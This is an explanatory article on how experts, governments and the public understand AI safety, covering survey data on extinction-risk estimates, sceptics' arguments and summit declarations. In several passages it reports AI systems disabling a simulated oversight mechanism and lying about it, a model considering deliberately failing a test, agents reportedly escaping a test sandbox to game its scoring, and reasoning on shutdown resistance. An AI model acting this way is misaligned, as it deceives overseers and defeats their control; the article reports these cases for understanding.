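# How experts, politicians and the public understand AI safety differently

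## What AI safety means and how science reaches the public

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. It includes laboratory work on how AI models behave, tests that developers run before they release a product, and proposals for law and oversight. Researchers began to use the label widely around 2016, and governments took it up in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Two people who both support "AI safety" can want quite different things, such as preventing human extinction or making sure chatbots give reliable medical advice.

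Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that learns patterns from huge collections of text, images or other data and can then perform many different tasks. Training repeatedly adjusts such a system's internal numbers until its outputs score well; no programmer writes out the rules it follows. Developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

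### What safety researchers study

Some harms come from misuse. For example, a teenager can upload an ordinary photograph of a classmate to an AI tool and get back a fake nude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists this "nudification" alongside cyberattacks as a kind of misuse that has grown steeply. Researchers try to remove the ability from a model so that later retraining doesn't restore it, and they build filters that keep abusive images out of the training data. Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature, but say progress is slower in getting companies to adopt common standards.

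The harm from a malfunction is unintended. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a court brief that cited judgments ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them. Bengio and colleagues class such fabrications as reliability failures, along with flawed code and misleading advice. They worry more about AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, because a person has less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

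Loss of control, the most speculative of these subjects, refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The evidence so far comes mostly from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. Because the instruction strongly encouraged such behaviour, the result is better evidence of what the models could do than of what they would do unprompted. A real loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the ability. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were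 describing behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because training rewards whatever scores well, which may differ from what the designers had in mind. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Alignment is only part of safety, because a model that does what its user intends can still help a criminal.

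An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These tests have become harder to trust because models increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use. When researchers evaluated OpenAI's model o3, its intermediate text included a guess that the task was a test and the question of whether to fail it on purpose.

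Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person gives that AI will cause such a catastrophe. In research, superintelligence means a hypothetical system that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used the word for AI in general. Not all researchers think an existential catastrophe would require superintelligence. Some worry that people will hand over so many decisions to less capable systems that they can no longer regain control.

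### The narrow and the wide sense

People disagree about how much of this belongs to "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical paper on the field's boundaries, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a narrow view they call the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that safety research exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. They find this view in how several organisations in the field explain their own purpose. The term has long been ambiguous. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who recalled that when the term became respectable around 2015 and 2016, people who cared about extinction used it as a euphemism for preventing extinction. An outsider who took the term literally would have missed their main concern.

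Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a wide view of AI safety, which includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. The field then covers bias in hiring software, loss of privacy and misinformation as well as rogue machines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these problems share causes: a language model produces hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both.

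The best-known empirical case for defining AI safety broadly is *AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383, which they sorted into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with systems that fail when their input data are messy or unusual (noise and outliers). The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aircraft and power stations. They argue that treating it as a matter of extinction shuts out researchers who come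 to the field from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenario resist safety measures in general.

The review shows that a large body of practical work exists, but it is weaker evidence of what the field cares about. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and, as its authors say, left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The search term "robust" also brought in a great deal of general machine learning. Bias is not one of the eight groups, though many people would expect it to be central to a wide definition of AI safety. A definition can be wide because it includes engineering reliability or because it includes social justice, and these topics attract different researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of engineering, because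 that would exclude theoretical work on why a capable system might seek power.

One argument for defining AI safety narrowly is that the field should attend only to existential risks because no other effect of AI matters as much. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) reports that this argument is popular, though it takes the other side. A society can recover from a bad decade in the labour market but not from extinction. Another argument is that no single body has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* compares the field with the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asks the reader to imagine that agency also retraining people who lose their jobs and cutting carbon emissions. A loose definition can also be abused. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns against "safetywashing",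 the overstatement of a commitment to safety, and notes that general progress often improves particular safety scores without lowering the overall risk. If every improvement in reliability counts as safety work, a company can claim credit for safety just by making its product better.

Defenders of the wide sense argue that serious harms may accumulate, so that damage to jobs and institutions ends in catastrophe without any sudden takeover. The charge of safetywashing can also apply to the narrow sense, since a developer that talks only about future catastrophe can sound responsible while opposing rules for the products it sells today. Some worry that work on catastrophe would lose its priority under the wide sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete on how much harm it prevents. This seems right in principle, but it assumes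 that funders and officials can compare a measured harm today with an unprecedented one later, and much of the case for a dedicated field is that they make this comparison badly.

In practice, the scope of AI safety has both narrowed and widened. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept fraud, effects on jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots. Casper and Mindermann's priorities range from child safety to loss of control over AI.

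Sources disagree on whether AI safety includes deliberate misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to security, while the glossary of Bengio and colleagues puts malicious misuse under safety. Politics also affects which term people use. *Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Trump administration and technology interests tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss it, and that some people now say "AI security" for this reason.

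How a survey defines AI safety can affect its results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers that defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. It found that 68% of respondents wanted the field to have more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Opinion may well have shifted, but the survey team cautions that the surveys' different definitions may explain the increase.

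### How science reaches the public

Scientists and officials have often attributed public distrust to ignorance. Science communication researchers call this the deficit model, the idea that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, so supplying facts will resolve the disagreement.

A classic case against it comes from sheep farming. In the spring of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep and, on scientific advice, told farmers the ban would last about three weeks because the soil would bind the caesium. Clay soils do this, but in the acid peat of the Cumbrian hills the grass could still take up the caesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers and published a well-known account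 in 1992, found that further explanation did not persuade them. Many remembered a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear plant and suspected that officials were hiding something. They had also seen scientists ignore their knowledge of their own animals, for example by penning hill sheep for an experiment after the farmers had said that penned sheep would lose condition.

Cases like this led researchers to propose a dialogue model, in which experts and the public should inform each other, because lay people have relevant values and knowledge. Citizens' assemblies, in which residents question experts and then deliberate, are one attempt to put this model into practice. The Cumbrian case does not show that accurate facts fail to persuade, however, because the facts the scientists supplied were wrong for that soil. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries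 and found that people who knew more science viewed it slightly more favourably. Information therefore affects attitudes, but much less than the deficit model implies.

Dialogue about AI is harder when experts and the public mean different things by the same word. In the blog post *Public engagement with AI*, science communication scholar Nerlich (2025) observes that a lay person takes "alignment" to mean AI that is good or safe in some general way, while a researcher may be thinking of a particular technical fault and describing it in vector mathematics. She wants each side to listen to the other, but doubts that better communication or more diverse voices would be enough while they share so few concepts. The public can still contribute without understanding the mathematics, since no calculation can settle how much risk is worth taking or whose intentions a system should follow.

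### Awareness, concern and comprehension

Awareness means having heard of a risk, concern means worrying about it, and comprehension means being able to explain how it would arise. People can be aware of a risk without being concerned about it, and concerned about it without comprehending it.

A man might fear AI because of the film *Terminator 2* (1991), in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. He would be aware of the idea that machines might turn on people, and worried by it. If a friend asked why a machine would do that, he might say that it woke up and came to hate us.

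His sister can explain why an AI system might resist being turned off without hating anyone. A system that pursues a goal over many steps has to choose among plans, and almost any goal, even finishing a long calculation, will go unmet if somebody turns the system off halfway. So the system will tend to favor plans that keep it running over plans that let its operators stop it, unless its designers have succeeded in making it defer to them. Philosophers call this pattern, which holds for many different goals, instrumental convergence. It does not require the system to be conscious or to fear death. She can also say that the argument leaves open whether real systems will plan this way, whether they could evade their operators, and whether anyone would put them in a position to try.

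She may well be calmer than the brother. Some experts who know the argument thoroughly expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A survey with only the question "How worried are you about AI?" would give the brother a higher score than her, and a campaign that frightened more people like him would raise the average score without increasing the number of people who could explain the risk.

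### Why AI is harder to explain than many sciences

Experts disagree about loss of control, so someone explaining it to the public cannot point to broad agreement among specialists, as a doctor explaining vaccination can. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible and others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and surveys of researchers find a similar spread. The word "expert" is also confusing, because it covers anyone who researches or builds AI, and most of these people are not safety researchers, who work on preventing harm. A journalist who quotes either kind of expert as if they spoke for science as a whole can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. Nobody can simply supply the facts, as the deficit model recommends, because the disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet.

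Existing AI systems change within months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Five months after that review, Casper and Mindermann reported that new models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A scientist's statement that current systems cannot do something may therefore be out of date by the time the public reads it. People who notice this may reasonably trust the next statement less.

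Many of the experts work for companies that develop AI. Contributors to the Singapore agenda include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in an individual capacity. Leaving them out would lose valuable knowledge, because developers know things about their systems that they have commercial reasons to keep private. But their jobs also give listeners reason to be suspicious, because a developer's warning can sound like an advertisement for how powerful its product is, and a reassurance can sound like an attempt to hold off regulation. People without technical training have few ways to check either claim.

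## Where AI experts disagree among themselves

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with LeCun, gives 10 to 20%. Some people on the list mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power, and they have different periods in mind. Different definitions alone could not explain the gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates.

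Most researchers have never published a p(doom), so surveys give a better idea of what they think. Severin Field used one to try to explain why experts disagree. A much larger series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts measures how far their estimates vary.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 answers. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from Cambridge ERA:AI, the fellowship that funded the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

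The safety group's scores reflect the views of only a few people from one fellowship. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111 (8 out of 86 is 9.3%), and every average score for the group is a multiple of one-seventh, so it probably had seven or eight members.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Some mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average scores for six of the statements were:

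| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
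| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who thought the risks overstated were also more likely to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. Experts who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, to think researchers should worry about catastrophe, and to want AGI to arrive later, if at all.

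It is less clear that experts form two camps. Field found correlations between answers, but these would also appear if opinions were spread along a continuum with most people somewhere in the middle. The academics' averages on the tool statements are all close to 3. Answers about whether AIs will be tools without goals also varied less than they would if most respondents firmly agreed or firmly disagreed.

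The groups differ most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether we can always turn AIs off. They are much closer on whether AIs will develop self-preservation drives. An academic in this sample might therefore half expect an advanced system to resist being switched off, and disagree with a safety researcher mainly about whether it would succeed. The groups also disagree about whether existing methods can produce AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs an unknown breakthrough can accept the whole argument about self-preservation and still not consider the problem urgent.

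Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which doesn't mean that 77% expect a catastrophe. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to concern researchers. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected that statement more firmly than the safety researchers did.

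### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the reason a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who said they knew the term well or a fair amount. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the true figure is higher if anyone in the 63% had come across the name.

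A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. For scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 58% had at most heard of the term.

People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, and that communication should begin by teaching the concepts. This applies the deficit model to AI experts instead of the public.

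The evidence that familiarity with safety concepts explains why experts disagree about the risks is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The comparison on scalable oversight looks stronger, but only 20 to 26 people knew the term well, and safety researchers may have made up a third of them. Safety researchers learn these terms through their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried.

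The same could be true of everyone else in the sample. A researcher who finds the risk plausible has more reason to read about it than one who finds it silly. Few astronomers can explain what astrologers mean by a "trine", but nobody would conclude that they doubt astrology because they haven't read enough about it. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. A sceptic could just as well argue that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work. A correlation can't establish that, or that doubt comes from not having read about the risk.

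About 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and sceptics less likely. We cannot tell whether the sceptics who did not reply knew more or less about the subject than those who did.

Experts can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% said they had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The phrase means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, which is roughly what anyone who trains a neural network does. Likewise, 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence". Field measured self-reported awareness of terms, which is a poor guide to whether respondents could explain or criticise the underlying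 arguments.

An experiment inside the survey gets closer to the question of cause. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts:

- an explanation of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- a well-known essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
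- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Russell's text got the best reception. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and respondents reacted similarly to very different texts. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them.

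The experiment does not support Field's explanation, but it is too small to rule it out. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a sample of that size would reveal only a large effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation by Russell should have reduced it noticeably. There is no sign that it did, though people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

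### What informed sceptics argue

LeCun is one sceptic who knows the argument. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote an article for *Scientific American* arguing that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans have both. Evolution gave humans a survival instinct, they argued, but nobody has to build one into a machine. Russell and others then debated instrumental convergence with LeCun online. Russell argued that a machine with a goal would not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful system an open-ended goal without safeguards. He expected mistakes, but thought engineers would correct them as they had with early cars and aircraft.

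LeCun and alignment researchers therefore disagree about engineering as much as about logic. LeCun's answer works if designers can reliably build in the safeguards they intend, and if early failures are small enough to learn from. Alignment researchers doubt the first condition because of results like the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. They doubt the second because a sufficiently capable system might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them.

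Both sides can cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to discover how the test's scoring worked and get around it. The agents did harm without any urge to dominate, as Russell would expect. But people also survived the failure and could study it, which is what LeCun expects.

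Other sceptics object to how the warnings are made. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong, and that they otherwise resemble religious arguments. A forecast of extinction does have this problem, because nobody would survive to confirm it. But parts of the argument can be tested. The case for worrying about loss of control would be weaker if increasingly capable models never interfered with oversight, even when it stood in the way of their task.

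Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both biology and computer science, thinks an AI that tried to engineer a virus to cause human extinction would probably fail. He compares making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and he argues that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, suggests that a much smarter system could trick a person into making the virus. The system would then not need to do the physical work itself, but Xing's main difficulty would remain, because skilled people find such work hard too. Larsen's answer relies on the system being far better at biology than they are, which nobody can check yet.

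Several respondents who wrote comments in Field's survey thought that current methods would never produce AGI. One objected to extrapolating from past trends, pointing out that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Another did expect serious harm, but from the gradual buildup of fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons rather than from an AI turning on its makers. Teaching this respondent about instrumental convergence would do little to settle the disagreement, which is about which danger deserves attention.

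Staff at leading AI companies also disagree. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) summarises a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague. In the same month, Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and many of them work on safety.

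### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, so the results mainly describe AI experts who do not specialise in safety.

AI Impacts published the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 respondents, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. A journalist could accurately report either figure, but the mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

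Other respondents were asked about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median answer was higher, at 10%, even though this outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual was being inconsistent, but the result suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate in mind and that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

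AI Impacts collected the answers for its next survey wave in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It kept 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

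The median answer to the general question about extinction or severe loss of power was now 10%, double the 2023 figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The spread is more informative than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. A reader replied in the comments that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, because either is far too high.

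AI researchers disagree about the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that 34% would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. They agree more about safety research, and 72% want more of it.

Most of the researchers surveyed were more worried about other harms than about extinction. When AI Impacts asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. These findings don't contradict the estimates of extinction risk, because a person can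 give a disaster a 10% chance and spend more time worrying about something that is already happening.

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be automated. In the 2024 wave, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The gap was wider in 2023, when Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts reported 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts says it is not clear why the answers differ so much. Depending on which question someone quotes, experts can appear to expect human-level AI within a generation or after most of today's readers have died.

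The word "catastrophic" causes similar confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers between them. In late 2025 its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. This sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts results, but the study's examples of a catastrophe include financial losses above $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack could cause without threatening humanity's survival.

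Survey results depend on which experts are asked as much as on how the questions are worded, including when a pollster compares "experts" with the public, as the Pew Research Center did in 2025. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. People at these companies see new models first and have the most to gain from selling them. Korzekwa and colleagues checked the 2023 wave and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that differences in who responded skewed the results, but it doesn't correct for the people AI Impacts never invited.

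Most of these answers are also dated, since Field's survey and the latest AI Impacts wave both came before the models of 2025 and 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. It is a small trade-press poll, so its percentages are rough. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, puts the share who would slow or stop it at more than half. About 30% of respondents found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. About 22% thought AGI already exists, while 52% thought reaching it will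 take a fundamental breakthrough.

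## How governments put AI safety into words

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and what "AI safety" covers, yet dozens of governments have signed joint statements on it. They were able to agree because these statements are declarations, which are political texts that leaders or ministers adopt at a summit. Unlike a treaty, a declaration has no legal force, so a government that ignores it risks embarrassment but not a court case.

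Negotiators go through a draft line by line, and a delegation that dislikes one phrase can hold up the rest. Suppose one government takes AI safety to mean keeping control of advanced systems, while another takes it to mean mainly preventing discrimination by hiring software. They could spend months arguing over a definition, or they could both sign a sentence affirming that AI safety matters. Diplomats call such deliberately vague wording constructive ambiguity. It lets governments start cooperating before they agree, but each can then tell its public that the text means what it wanted.

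The choice of verb in a statement on AI safety affects how much a government has promised. A government that says it "will" share test results has made a promise that others can check. If it says it "intends to take steps toward" sharing them, it has promised only to try, and if it "recognises the importance" of sharing them, it has promised nothing. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when a promise applies.

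### Three statements without a definition

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. In the opening paragraph, they affirmed that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", without defining any of these four terms.

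The signatories were more specific about the risks, warning that the most capable general-purpose models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They also listed bias, privacy, fairness and transparency as matters to address. Researchers worried about extinction and campaigners against biased software could therefore both quote the text to support their concerns.

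The countries that signed the declaration agreed to identify risks that concerned them all, build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They also resolved to support an international network of researchers and to meet again. The declaration did not require them to change any laws or test any models.

The UK government, which hosted the summit, described the result more boldly than the declaration did. Its press release (UK government, 2023) announced an agreement "establishing a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI", although the declaration described a shared scientific understanding of the risks as something still to be built. A day later, the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it "a shared consensus". The US and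 China had both signed the same warning about catastrophe, which was worth announcing. But they had agreed only that such harm was possible, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely it is.

Ten countries and the EU signed the next text at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024, this time without China. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) reproduces it in full. The leaders said they intended to use scientific assessments such as the *International AI Safety Report* to guide their policies "where appropriate", and to coordinate their work on research, testing and standards. They listed possible steps, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and accidents, and creating evaluations together. They also said they aimed to build an international network. They used the term "AI safety" throughout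 but never defined it. The closest they came was to describe its purpose, calling safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation".

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were government institutes and offices that test AI or support its testing, from nine countries and the European Commission. Kenya had joined since the Seoul summit, while Germany and Italy, which signed there, had no founding member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work toward common testing practices, find shared ways to interpret test results, and involve countries at every level of development. Each of the four plans includes the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

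The institutes wrote more concretely than the leaders had, perhaps because they would have to do the work. They wanted a common *technical* understanding of risks and how to reduce them, but they too left "AI safety" undefined. They also wrote that they would "help drive technical alignment on AI safety research", meaning that the institutes should make their methods consistent. A reader who knows the word "alignment" from AI research could easily mistake this for a programme on the alignment problem.

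### From an intention to a promise

On the day the Seoul agreement was signed, the UK government announced it in a press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which made several of the commitments sound firmer than they were.

| Subject | What the leaders signed | What the UK announced |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | An intent to "take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding on aspects of AI safety" | "nations will forge a common understanding of AI safety" |
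| Information about models | Steps that "may include" sharing it "as appropriate" | "This will include sharing information about models" |
| Technical methods | "endeavouring to promote complementarity and interoperability" | The network "will build" both |
| The network | A "shared ambition" to develop one | An agreement that "has committed nations to work together to launch" one |

The most important change is to the line about understanding. The leaders said only that they intended to take steps toward fostering a common understanding. A government that had sent a few scientists to a workshop could still say it had kept its word, even if no common understanding existed ten years later. The press release turned this intention into a promise by saying that the nations "will forge" a common understanding.

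The word "scientific" also disappeared. A common scientific understanding might cover how to measure whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, but it wouldn't cover how much of that help is tolerable or whether biased software belongs under AI safety, because those questions can't be settled by measurement. Without "scientific", the promise appears to include such questions.

The leaders' phrase "aspects of AI safety" also let every government leave out the aspects it didn't want to discuss. The UK dropped the words "aspects of" too, and announced an understanding of AI safety as a whole. The eleven signatories hadn't agreed to settle what AI safety means, and the text they signed suggests that they had avoided the question. But someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that they were about to settle it.

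A press release has to be short, and this one pointed readers to the full statement. The promised network was launched on time, six months later, so the stronger wording proved right on that point. It's hard to know how many people the wording misled. Few members of the public read government press releases, but journalists on a deadline do, and they may never open the full statement.

### What the network produced

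The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network, published what they had agreed in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight practices for people who test AI systems:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Publish the methods, so that others can in principle repeat the test.
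- Match the test conditions to the purpose.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Estimate the uncertainty, and test under realistic conditions.
- Consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

Testers can easily go wrong without this advice, though some of it sounds obvious. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model could ever help with a cyberattack should give it good tools and carefully written instructions, and look for its best performance, while one who wants to know what an ordinary customer will get from it should use it as a customer would. The same model might complete an attack in the first test and fail in the second, so a minister who saw only one score, without knowing which test produced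 it, could conclude either that the model can help with an attack or that it can't.

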